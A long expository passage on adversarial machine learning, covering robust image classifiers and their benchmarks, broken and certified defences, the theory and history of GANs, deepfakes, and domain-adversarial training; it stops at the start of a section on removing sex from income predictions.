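In 2017, the best digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 89.3% against the strongest attack they tried. Their CIFAR-10 network did much worse, classifying 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in its training and 45.8% under a twenty-step version. Robustness also depended heavily on network size. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label, although they could learn to classify unaltered pictures well.

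The twenty-move attack on that network was a search that could miss successful changes, so 45.8% was an upper limit on the true figure. Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model, so that results are comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a study of that leaderboard, reports that the best CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. AutoAttack is a harder test than the 2017 attack, so the improvement is probably somewhat larger than the gap between 46% and 75%. Even so, an attacker who changes each value by at most 3% can still fool the best model on about a quarter of the pictures.

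The model at the top of the leaderboard combines adversarial training with *MeanSparse* (2024), a step added after training. It blocks small variations around the average value of each internal feature, so an attacker has fewer variations to exploit. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% robust accuracy in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). This is close to the record, and their clean accuracy of 95.76% is higher than the top model's. Gains in 2026 have been small. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) raised a smaller network's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

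Much of the progress came from more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and researchers now add millions more from image generators. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on one of their networks. When nine in ten of the training pictures were synthetic, its robust accuracy against a 40-move PGD attack was 74%, up from 57% with the original pictures alone, and its clean accuracy was 94%, up from 77%.

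### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but not the score an ordinary model would have achieved. Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, in four combinations of image set and attack limit. The average drop in accuracy from the best ordinary model ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points. Some of that drop occurs because robustness researchers often use older network designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average drop was 3.5 to 17.5 points, though Bunzel had to substitute a related design for about half of the models.

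Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, suggests comparing models on the mixture of attacked and ordinary inputs they are likely to meet. The table applies this to the most robust model in each of three of Bunzel's settings. The last column gives the share of inputs that must be attacked before the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall, assuming the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong.

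| Pictures | Limit on each value | Robust model: clean accuracy | Robust model: robust accuracy | Best ordinary model: clean accuracy | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% | 7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 32% |

Few services can expect one input in six to be an attack of exactly this kind. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which is often wrong. One successful attack on a face-recognition lock may matter more than a hundred employees having to try twice. The calculation also assumes the same attack rate for both models, although attackers may well prefer the weaker one.

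Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is unavoidable. If part of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from fragile features, then a network that learns to ignore those features will do worse on unaltered pictures, whatever the training method. But the gap has narrowed on CIFAR-10, and extra data has improved accuracy on both altered and unaltered pictures. The digit experiments of 2014 show that there may be no trade-off on an easy enough task.

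### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. In one of them, the loss is roughly

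A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E does not, so it sets a limit on what scale can achieve. Both B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures.

According to the formulas, earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their data. By better balancing network size and data, Bartoldson and colleagues set a new record for robust accuracy of 73.71%. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best model. This would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

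They then looked at why a ceiling might exist. Their best model had failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures, and they showed these to three members of the research team and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. The people got about 64% of them right. Assuming they would also have recognised every picture the model got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had either left no clear sign of the original object or replaced it with a convincing different one. Such pictures are a poor test of a classifier, and without them the model's score rises to 79.49%.

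The agreement between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but both are rough. The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any network yet trained. The human figure comes from three people who knew the purpose of the test and looked at pictures designed to fool a machine rather than people. Attacking a different model would also have produced different pictures. The finding about invalid pictures is firmer because anyone can look at them. Changes within the 8/255 limit sometimes alter what a picture shows, so 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark.

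### What the simulated attacker leaves out

In adversarial training, the attacker is a search procedure that the defender writes and runs. It has full access to the network's weights. The defender can restart it at any time and uses the pictures it alters only for training. Unlike the owner of a spam filter, the defender wants this opponent to be as strong as possible, because a weak search misses some of the network's mistakes, and the training loss then makes the network look safer than it is.

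The same game can serve an attacker, who keeps the network that alters the pictures instead of the classifier. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) trained a network to alter pictures alongside a classifier that learned to label the altered pictures correctly. They aimed to use the altering network to attack classifiers they had no access to. Under idealised conditions, they proved that the game has a Nash equilibrium, at which the alterations work as well as possible against whichever classifier of a given type is hardest to fool. In the linear case, the equilibrium attack is the one from the example above, which shifts every input by the full limit against the sign of its weight.

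The training protects a classifier only against changes in the permitted set. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy fell sharply when changes were slightly larger. Other researchers broke it by limiting the sum of the changes to all pixels instead, which allowed an attacker to alter a few pixels a lot. The best defences of 2018 also failed outside the permitted set, which Goodfellow linked to their training directly on the benchmark's own attack. This is a serious gap because, as Gilmer and colleagues complained, real attackers rarely keep to such limits.

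Training on a different set of changes alters which changes a classifier can handle, but it still fails on others. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs and trained classifiers to recognise the photographs despite them. The classifiers could handle patterns with new shapes but not new colours. Six people shown one such pattern at several strengths scored above 93% at each.

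Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 existing models, most of them without adversarial training, on patterns, colour noise, blurring, artistic styles and other visible changes. On average, a tenfold increase in model size cut the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in training data cut it by about 3. Ordinary progress in image recognition therefore gives some protection against visible changes, but that protection grows slowly.

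### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and reduces accuracy, so researchers have proposed many alternatives. Most did well in their first tests but failed later. In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow attributed the difficulty to the order of moves, since a defender who goes first faces attacks designed for that defence. Testing a new defence only on existing attacks in effect lets the attacker go first, and the defender usually wins in that order.

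In 2015, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, a well-known defence that trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of plain labels. The attacks of the time mostly failed against it. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner adapted an attack to the defence and found that a distilled network was no better protected than an ordinary one. The following year they evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Several researchers proposed cropping the picture before classifying it, but this also fails against an attacker who knows about the cropping.

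Many of these failures have the same cause, known as gradient masking. FGSM and PGD both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If a designer adds a stage that rounds every input value to one of a few levels, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and both attacks stop working. But the network still gets some slightly changed pictures wrong, and an attacker can find them by attacking a similar network without the rounding and then using the resulting pictures on the original. If attacks made on another network succeed where direct attacks fail, the defence has probably masked the gradient without removing the network's weaknesses.

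One automated test in *Auto-ART* (2026) detected 11 of 12 known cases of masking. RobustBench limits its ranking to defences without randomness or an internal search, because either can obstruct slope-based attacks without making the network more robust. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, if they lower that defence's score. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), breaking a single defence is now so routine that academics seldom count it as a research contribution. That benchmark tests whether language-model agents can break published image defences without human help.

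Adversarial training with PGD has held up better than these alternatives. It leaves the gradients available to attackers, and Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited people to attack their networks. By mid-2018, after months of public attempts, researchers still regarded the digit classifier as highly robust within its norm ball. But the evidence for this robustness, like the evidence for the failed defences, is that people have tried to break it and have not got very far. The robust accuracies on the leaderboard are upper bounds that a better search could lower.

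### Certified defences

A certified defence replaces the search for the worst change with a proof that no permitted change can alter the label. For the linear classifier, the worst change moves the score by 0.96, so a picture with a score of 1.5 is safe from every attack within the limit, and one with a score of 0.5 is not. For a deep network, the worst change is unknown, so the defender has to prove an upper bound on how far any permitted change can move the score. If that bound is too high, few pictures can be certified.

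Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the majority label. It doesn't require analysing the inside of the network. A small change to the original picture only slightly changes the mixture of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 90% of the copies get the same label, the label is safe from any change with a length of up to about 0.64, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes and each input is on a scale from 0 to 1. The defender estimates the 90% from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known probability of error.

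The standard benchmark attack can change every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255. Such a change has a length of about 1.74, so this guarantee would not cover it. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over the picture, alters each value by only about 3/255. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify, which lowers clean accuracy.

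Certificates solve the problem of adaptive attackers, because a proof holds whatever method the attacker uses. But each certificate covers only changes within a particular norm ball, and cropping the picture or covering part of it with a sticker may produce an image outside every ball for which a proof exists. Spam is harder still, because nobody has specified the set of all messages that carry a given advertisement, which a proof would need.

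## Generative adversarial networks: one network judges what the other makes

Like adversarial training, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a classifier on inputs made to fool it, but the designer afterwards keeps the network that makes the inputs.

Generative modelling means learning from a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, to produce new ones that could have belonged to it. The loss is hard to define because a good new face matches none of the examples exactly, so there is no right answer to compare it with. *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025) describes how this problem led to the idea of generative adversarial networks in 2014. Some of Goodfellow's fellow students in Montreal planned to check whether generated pictures had the right average brightness, then the right correlations between pairs of pixels, then the right statistics for triplets.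 Even a picture of 1,000 pixels has about 166 million triplets, too many for their hardware. Goodfellow suggested training a second network to find a thousand or so features worth checking. The others objected that one network was hard enough to train. Goodfellow tried it the same night, mostly with code from an earlier paper, and the first run produced recognisable handwritten digits.

### Two networks and one value function

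Later that year Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set out the method. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z), such as a picture. The discriminator, D, takes a sample and outputs its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. A single value function describes the game:

V(D, G) = average over real samples x of log D(x) + average over random z of log(1 − D(G(z)))

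Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. Suppose D gives a real picture 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. With natural logarithms, V for this pair is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If G improves until D gives its picture 0.6, V falls to about −1.02. If D cannot tell the two apart and gives both 0.5, V is about −1.39.

In each round of training, the program first takes a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, and moves D's weights one small step in the direction that raises V. It then draws fresh random numbers and moves G's weights one step in the direction that lowers V. Training D to completion before every generator step would follow the minimax formula more closely, but it would take far too much computation, and D would start to memorise the training data. The method allows several discriminator steps per generator step, though Goodfellow and colleagues used only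 one in their experiments.

To update the generator, the program calculates backwards through the discriminator, D. It works out how D's output would change with each pixel of a generated picture, and then how each pixel would change with the generator's weights. The fast gradient sign method uses the same kind of calculation as the first step to attack a classifier, but it changes the picture itself rather than the weights of a network that generates pictures.

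The first results were promising but mixed. The GAN scored 225 on handwritten digits, against 214 for the best of three older models, on a rough estimate of how well each model predicted unseen data. On faces it scored 2,057, against 2,110 for the best older model. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the estimate was unreliable, and claimed only that their samples were at least competitive.

### What the best discriminator computes

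For a fixed generator, we can work out the best possible discriminator one sample at a time. Let a be the probability of a sample x in the real data, p_data(x), and b its probability under the generator, p_g(x). The sample's contribution to V is

a log D + b log(1 − D)

The slope of this with respect to D is a/D − b/(1 − D). It is zero when a(1 − D) = bD, which gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

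The slope falls as D rises, so this point is a maximum. The derivation assumes that D can take any value at each x, regardless of its values at other points.

Suppose only two pictures exist, one of a cat and one of a dog. The data contain them equally often, but the generator makes the cat 90% of the time. The best discriminator gives the cat 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, and the dog 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Both generated pictures are perfect copies of real ones. The cat gets the lower value only because the generator makes it too often, so the discriminator's output depends on proportions as well as realism.

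Substituting D* into V gives the generator's true cost, on the assumption that the discriminator always plays its best:

max over D of V(D, G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, we first average the two distributions, which here gives 0.7 for the cat and 0.3 for the dog. Then, for each original distribution, we multiply each probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the average, and add the results. For the data, this sum is 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087. For the generator, it is 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.116. The divergence is the mean of the two sums, about 0.102 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). V is therefore about −1.386 + 0.203 = −1.183.

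The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when they have no samples in common. So the generator's best strategy is to reproduce the distribution of the data exactly. The best discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every sample.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this point if D plays its best in every round and each generator step adjusts the probabilities p_g directly. For any fixed D, V is a linear function of those probabilities. The largest of many linear functions is convex, so the generator is minimizing a function with a single lowest point. Real training adjusts weights instead, so the proof no longer applies. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper and published its reviews, objected that the result "says nothing about realistic situations". Goodfellow and colleagues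 replied that the proof was meant to show that the criterion is sensible, as similar proofs do for other methods. That seems fair, since the proof shows that the game has the right optimum, but it gives little reason to expect real training to reach it.

### A different loss for the generator

Early in training, the generator's pictures are obviously fake, and the discriminator D assigns them a near-zero probability of being real. Under the original loss, log(1 − D), the generator then gets almost no gradient to learn from.

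A discriminator computes a score, which can be any number, and converts it to a probability, D, that the picture is real. If D is 0.01 for a generated picture, the generator's original loss changes by only about 0.01 for each unit of change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator minimise −log D instead. For the same picture, this loss changes by about 0.99 per unit, 99 times as much. When D is 0.5, the two losses are equally steep. Both losses fall as D rises for generated pictures, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that both versions of the game have the same resting point.

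But the new game is not zero-sum. When the discriminator gives a generated picture a 0.01 probability of being real, its loss is −log 0.99, about 0.01, and the generator's is −log 0.01, about 4.6. If the picture improves until that probability is 0.5, the discriminator's loss rises by about 0.7 while the generator's falls by about 3.9. No single value function describes this game, so the divergence calculated above applies to a version that people rarely train. Goodfellow wrote in 2016 that the change had a purely practical motive.

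### Mode collapse

The cat and dog example also shows a common way for GAN training to fail. If the discriminator stays fixed at 0.36 for the cat and 0.83 for the dog, the generator's best reply is to make only dogs, because the dog has the higher value. Retraining the discriminator then moves the cat's value to 1 and the dog's to 1/3, so the generator's best reply is now to make only cats. Training can alternate between these two replies forever without reaching the even mixture in the data.

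Solving the minimax problem "min over G of max over D" leads to a generator that copies the data. Reversing the order, to "max over D of min over G", leads to a generator that produces only the sample the discriminator currently rates highest. Goodfellow points out that when both networks take gradient steps at once, training doesn't clearly follow either order and often behaves like the second.

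The result is called mode collapse, where a mode is one of the clusters or kinds in the data. The generator rarely collapses to a single picture. More often it makes many pictures with the same colours, or several views of the same dog. On a toy dataset with several clusters, one generator made a single cluster at a time and switched whenever the discriminator learned to reject it. Goodfellow blames the training procedure rather than the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which researchers used to blame, because GANs that minimise other measures collapse too.

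One remedy lets the discriminator compare each sample with others in its batch, so it can reject sixteen pictures of the same dog even if each would look real on its own. Another calculates the generator's gradient as if the discriminator had already taken several more steps, so that concentrating all the samples on the output the discriminator currently rates as most realistic no longer appears to help. Looking ahead by ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced the problem, although finding the discriminator's true best response would take tens of thousands of steps.

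*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed what the second network measures. Suppose all the real data lie at 0 on a line and all the generated samples lie at another point, θ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.69 whether θ is 5 or 0.01, so it doesn't indicate which way to move θ. A similar problem can easily arise with pictures, because realistic ones are a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and the real and generated pictures may hardly overlap. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is probability times distance moved. On the line, it is 5 when θ is 5 and 0.01 when θ is 0.01. If the cat and dog pictures are one unit apart, the generator has to move a probability of 0.4 from cat to dog, so the distance is 0.4.

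The network that estimates this distance is called a critic, and it outputs a score of any size instead of a probability. Training increases the gap between the critic's scores, measured as its average on real data minus its average on generated data. The score can't change by more than one per unit of distance between inputs, because otherwise the gap could grow without limit. When θ is 5, the best critic's score falls steadily from the data to the generated samples, so the gap is 5 and the slope leads the generator towards the data from any position.

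The condition is hard to enforce. Arjovsky and colleagues kept every weight within a small range, which they called a terrible way to do it, and later versions penalise steep slopes instead. Arjovsky and colleagues saw no mode collapse in their experiments, but the practical advantage may be smaller than the theory suggests. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) gave several kinds of GAN similar amounts of tuning and found none that consistently beat the 2014 version with the changed generator loss.

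### Police or teacher

The 2014 paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each side forces the other to improve until nobody can tell the forged money from the genuine. Two years later, Goodfellow also described the discriminator as "more like a teacher".

Much of the procedure fits the second picture better. A counterfeiter whose banknote is refused learns only that somebody refused it, whereas the generator receives a direction and a strength of correction for every pixel. It never has direct access to a real image, so all its information about the data comes through the discriminator. A counterfeiter would not want better police, but Goodfellow argued against holding back a discriminator that is far ahead of the generator, because it correctly estimates how real and generated data differ only when it plays its best. After training, the designer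 usually discards the discriminator. In the ideal case, it outputs 1/2 for everything and so could not detect fakes anyway.

Unlike a teacher, who succeeds when the pupil does, the discriminator is trained to minimize a loss that rises as the generator improves. That loss does not reward useful feedback. This is why training stalled in the original game when the discriminator confidently rejected the generator's output, and why the feedback can make a generator switch from producing cats to producing dogs and back.

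A generator might also learn to exploit flaws in the discriminator's judgments. Adversarial examples show that a classifier can confidently label a picture that has none of the features a person would look for. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that this might make GAN training inefficient. They also complained that people confused GANs with adversarial examples, and the shared word probably added to the confusion. Each round of GAN training retrains the discriminator on the generator's latest attempts, so a trick that fools it should soon stop working. The discriminator therefore goes through something close to adversarial training, although people usually train a GAN to get the generator.

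Goodfellow conceded that the cooperative view had not changed the mathematics. That view probably describes the designer's setup better than it describes the game. The two losses conflict, but the designer owns both networks, passes what one has learned to the other, and keeps the one that benefits.

Passing gradients from the discriminator to the generator works only if the generator's output can change by small amounts. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but there is no such small step from one word to another. When a NIPS reviewer suggested generating sentences, the researchers replied that this would require extending the method.

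When gradients cannot pass from the discriminator to the learner, the discriminator's output can still serve as a reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), used this approach to train simulated robots from demonstrations. The discriminator receives a situation and the action taken in it, and estimates whether the pair came from the expert or the learner. The learner earns a higher reward when its actions look more like the expert's, so nobody has to define good walking by hand. It then improves through ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs only rewards. The discriminator gives less guidance this way, because the learner receives only a number and has to find out by trial and error how to raise it. In most of the nine control tasks tested, GAIL worked better than directly copying the expert's actions when demonstrations were scarce.

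### Schmidhuber's claim to the idea

Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that GANs are a special case of artificial curiosity, the 1990 scheme described earlier, in which one network (the controller) earns rewards for the mistakes of another (the predictor). *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* gives the steps that turn this into a GAN:

1. Limit each trial to a single action, and give the controller no input except random numbers. Its action is to output a picture.
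2. In a fixed share of trials, replace that picture with one from the training set.
3. Let the environment answer 1 if the picture is in the training set and 0 if it is not.
4. Train the predictor to guess the answer, and reward the controller when the guess is wrong.

The controller is then a generator and the predictor is a discriminator. The match is close but not perfect, because the environment would return 1 if the controller output an exact copy of a training picture, whereas a GAN labels everything from the generator as fake. This difference would almost never matter with photographs.

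Artificial curiosity and GANs differ more in purpose than in their formulas. Curiosity was a way to make an agent explore, and *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* describes how it can fail. An agent rewarded for prediction errors may stay forever in front of a television showing random noise, which is unpredictable. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the predictor's improvement instead of its error. A GAN doesn't need this correction, because whether a picture is in the training set is not random.

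The reply from the GAN's inventors concerns another of Schmidhuber's methods, predictability minimization, from 1991. It encodes data as a list of numbers while a second network tries to predict each number from the rest. Training the encoder to defeat the predictor makes the numbers independent of each other. In 2014 a NIPS reviewer, whom Goodfellow later identified as Schmidhuber, observed that a GAN runs this backwards, from independent random numbers to data, and asked whether "inverse PM" would be a better name. The published paper answers with three differences:

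- Competition is the whole of GAN training, but only an extra pressure in predictability minimization, alongside some other task.
- One GAN network's entire output is the other's input, whereas the older method compares two single numbers.
- GANs play a minimax game, whereas the older method minimises an objective.

Schmidhuber (2019) rejects the last of these, since the encoder in predictability minimization maximises the same function that the predictor minimises. He seems to be right about this, and the first difference looks more substantial. Another forerunner was a 2010 blog post in which Olli Niemitalo described, but did not build, a network that fills in missing parts of an image while a second network learns to spot the filled-in parts.

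The minimax form was not new in 2014, and a fair history would give the 1990 work more space than the GAN paper did. The 1990 work described a general scheme that can be specialised into a GAN, but it did not provide a method for making pictures. Researchers in Montreal contributed the estimate of the ratio between real and generated data, the proof about the equilibrium and the working image generator.

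### After diffusion models

GANs led image generation for about five years, until diffusion models overtook them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps, often dozens. Training involves one network and one loss to minimise, with no opponent. Goodfellow told Bauman in November 2025 that GANs are no longer the state of the art largely because they require training a second network inside the training of the first, the complication the students had objected to in 2014. He added that many image generators still use adversarial training as a component.

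The main advantage of a GAN over a diffusion model is speed. A diffusion model runs a large network once for every denoising step, whereas a GAN needs only one run per picture. Training a model to go from noise to the finished picture in one step, without a GAN loss, tends to give blurred results. Goodfellow's tutorial shows why, using a network that predicts the next frame in a video of a turning head. Several next frames are possible, and the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a blend of them all, in which the ears almost vanish. Adding a GAN loss gave a sharp head, because a discriminator easily recognises a blend as fake.

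*Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) describes a fast model trained both to match a slow diffusion model and to fool a discriminator. It could produce a picture in a single step, and with four steps it matched the quality of SDXL, a leading diffusion model of the time. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained diffusion model that was trained further against a discriminator, which compared its output with real data. The resulting model generates two seconds of high-definition video in one step. In such systems, the model has already learned what pictures look like from the diffusion stage, so the adversarial game is less likely to fail.

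Pure GANs have also improved. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that GANs' reputation for instability comes from outdated losses. Their model, R3GAN, scores each generated picture relative to a real one instead of on its own, and penalises the discriminator for steep slopes around both real and generated pictures. They prove that training with this loss converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. On a standard test for mode collapse with 1,000 kinds of image, a model trained with this loss produced all 1,000, while one trained with the classic loss and the same penalties produced about 700. R3GAN has a simpler design than StyleGAN2, the best-known GAN for faces, and made better pictures on several datasets. These results suggest that much of the trouble described above was avoidable. R3GAN has not returned GANs to the forefront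 of image generation, where people now expect to type a description and get a picture.

### Fast progress in pictures, slow progress in robustness

In the 2019 talk *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini compared two kinds of adversarial research. GANs went from the small, crude pictures of 2014 to the convincing faces of *Progressive Growing of GANs* in three years. Research on attacks and defences made what Carlini called "less impressive" progress in the six years from 2013 to 2019. The talk also covered defences published at six leading conferences between 2016 and 2018. Attackers had broken all or most of the defences from five of the conferences, and some of those from the sixth.

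Carlini asked why, and part of the answer must be that the two fields have different standards of success. A GAN does well if most of its pictures look good, since people can discard the bad ones. A robust classifier fails on a picture if any permitted change to it causes a misclassification, and there are too many possible changes to list. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 did rise a good deal after 2017, but people can't see that improvement the way they can see it in generated faces.

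GAN researchers also controlled both networks and could redesign either one when training stalled, whereas the final test of a robust classifier is an attack by someone its developers don't control.

GAN research may have progressed faster than robustness research because deceiving a classifier is generally easier than building one that nothing deceives. A GAN's generator tries to get inputs past a classifier, so GAN researchers make progress when the attack succeeds, whereas robustness researchers are trying to stop such attacks. The argument isn't conclusive, because a generator, unlike most adversarial examples, has to deceive a classifier that keeps learning, and has to do it with pictures that also convince people.

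Carlini concluded that the field should measure progress by how much it learns rather than how much robustness it gains. By that measure, the broken defences had some value, since researchers learned general lessons from several of them, such as how masked gradients mislead an evaluation. That measure is reasonable for researchers, but it is of little help to someone who has to deploy a classifier now.

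### Deepfakes

People have used GANs to generate faces for fake accounts and fraud, and to swap real people's faces into videos without their consent. Goodfellow said in 2025 that AI fakes can now be very hard to tell from real pictures. These fakes harm the people pictured and the people who believe them, and whoever made or spread a fake is responsible. The conflict in GAN training is not the cause of the harm, since diffusion models, which can be trained without an adversary, now make equally convincing fakes. Removing the discriminator from image generation would therefore not remove the danger, and making the training game more cooperative would not make the results safer.

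The contrived game in a GAN can overlap with a real conflict over detecting fakes. A detector estimates whether a picture is real, as a discriminator does. If the detector's owner publishes its weights, a forger can use it as the discriminator in a GAN and train a generator until its pictures pass. The owner can retrain the detector on the new fakes, but the forger, like a spammer, chooses when to move next and has no reason to give the owner any gradients in return.

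## Networks trained to hide information from a second network

Designers can also use two competing networks, as in a GAN, to make two sets of real data hard to tell apart, or to keep a person's sex from influencing a model's predictions. One network is meant to do an ordinary task, such as reading digits, without using certain information. The adversary is a second network that learns to find that information.

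### Matching two datasets

A classifier trained on one kind of data often does badly on another. For example, a developer may have half a million labelled, computer-generated pictures of house numbers but only unlabelled photographs of real ones. Researchers call the labelled set the source and the unlabelled set the target.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a network with three parts. A feature extractor turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. A label predictor uses the features to name the digit in the picture, and a domain classifier uses them to estimate which dataset the picture came from. Training adjusts the label predictor and the domain classifier to make fewer mistakes, and adjusts the feature extractor to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier. If the two datasets produce similar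 features, a rule learned on one should also work on the other.

The method follows a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. A classifier's error on the target is, with high probability, no more than the sum of four terms:

- its error on the source
- a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two datasets apart
- an allowance for sample size
- a term that is small only if some single classifier does well on both datasets.

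Researchers estimate the second term as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to separate the datasets. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right. Domain-adversarial training lowers the first two terms but does not directly control the last. For example, the two datasets' features can match overall even if the target's images of the digit 3 have features like those of the source's 8s.

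### Gradient reversal

If the extractor simply followed the slope of the domain classifier's loss, its features would make the datasets easier to tell apart. Ganin and Victor Lempitsky had already solved this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) with a gradient reversal layer, placed between the extractor and the domain classifier. A training step then works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of pictures, half from the source and half from the target.
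2. It computes their features, which pass through the reversal layer unchanged. It then computes the label loss L_y on the source pictures and the domain loss L_d on all of them.
3. It works backwards to find how each loss changes with each weight. At the reversal layer, it multiplies the slope of L_d by −λ before passing it on to the extractor.
4. It updates the weights θ of all three parts, with step size μ:

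- label predictor: θ_y ← θ_y − μ · ∂L_y/∂θ_y
- domain classifier: θ_d ← θ_d − μ · ∂L_d/∂θ_d
- feature extractor: θ_f ← θ_f − μ · (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

Suppose that raising one of the extractor's weights increases the label loss at a rate of 0.5 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.3. With λ = 1, the combined slope is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the weight falls, but more slowly than it would without the domain classifier. With λ = 2, the slope is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the weight rises. This makes the labels slightly less accurate but helps hide where the picture came from.

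In their image classification experiments, Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to 1, using λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. Keeping λ small at first limits the effect of the domain classifier's gradients, which are mostly noise while it has learned little.

The table shows the share of target pictures classified correctly. The last column gives the result for a network trained on labeled target pictures, which is a rough upper limit.

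| Source | Target | Source only | Domain-adversarial | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | The same digits blended into colour photographs | 52.25% | 76.66% | 95.96% |
| Computer-made house numbers | Photographed house numbers | 86.74% | 91.09% | 92.20% |
| Photographed house numbers | Handwritten digits | 54.90% | 73.85% | 99.42% |
| Computer-made road signs | Photographed road signs | 79.00% | 88.65% | 99.80% |

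Ganin and colleagues also tested object recognition with 31 kinds of object. When they trained the network on Amazon product pictures and tested it on webcam pictures, their method raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0%. When they trained on webcam pictures and tested on pictures from a better camera, or the reverse, accuracy was already above 96% without the method, so there was little to gain.

The method failed when the source was handwritten digits and the target was photographed house numbers. Accuracy stayed at about 25%, with or without the domain classifier. A network trained only on handwritten digits gave the two datasets very different features, which probably explains the failure. The method seems to need some initial overlap between the features of the two datasets.

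### Removing sex from income predictions

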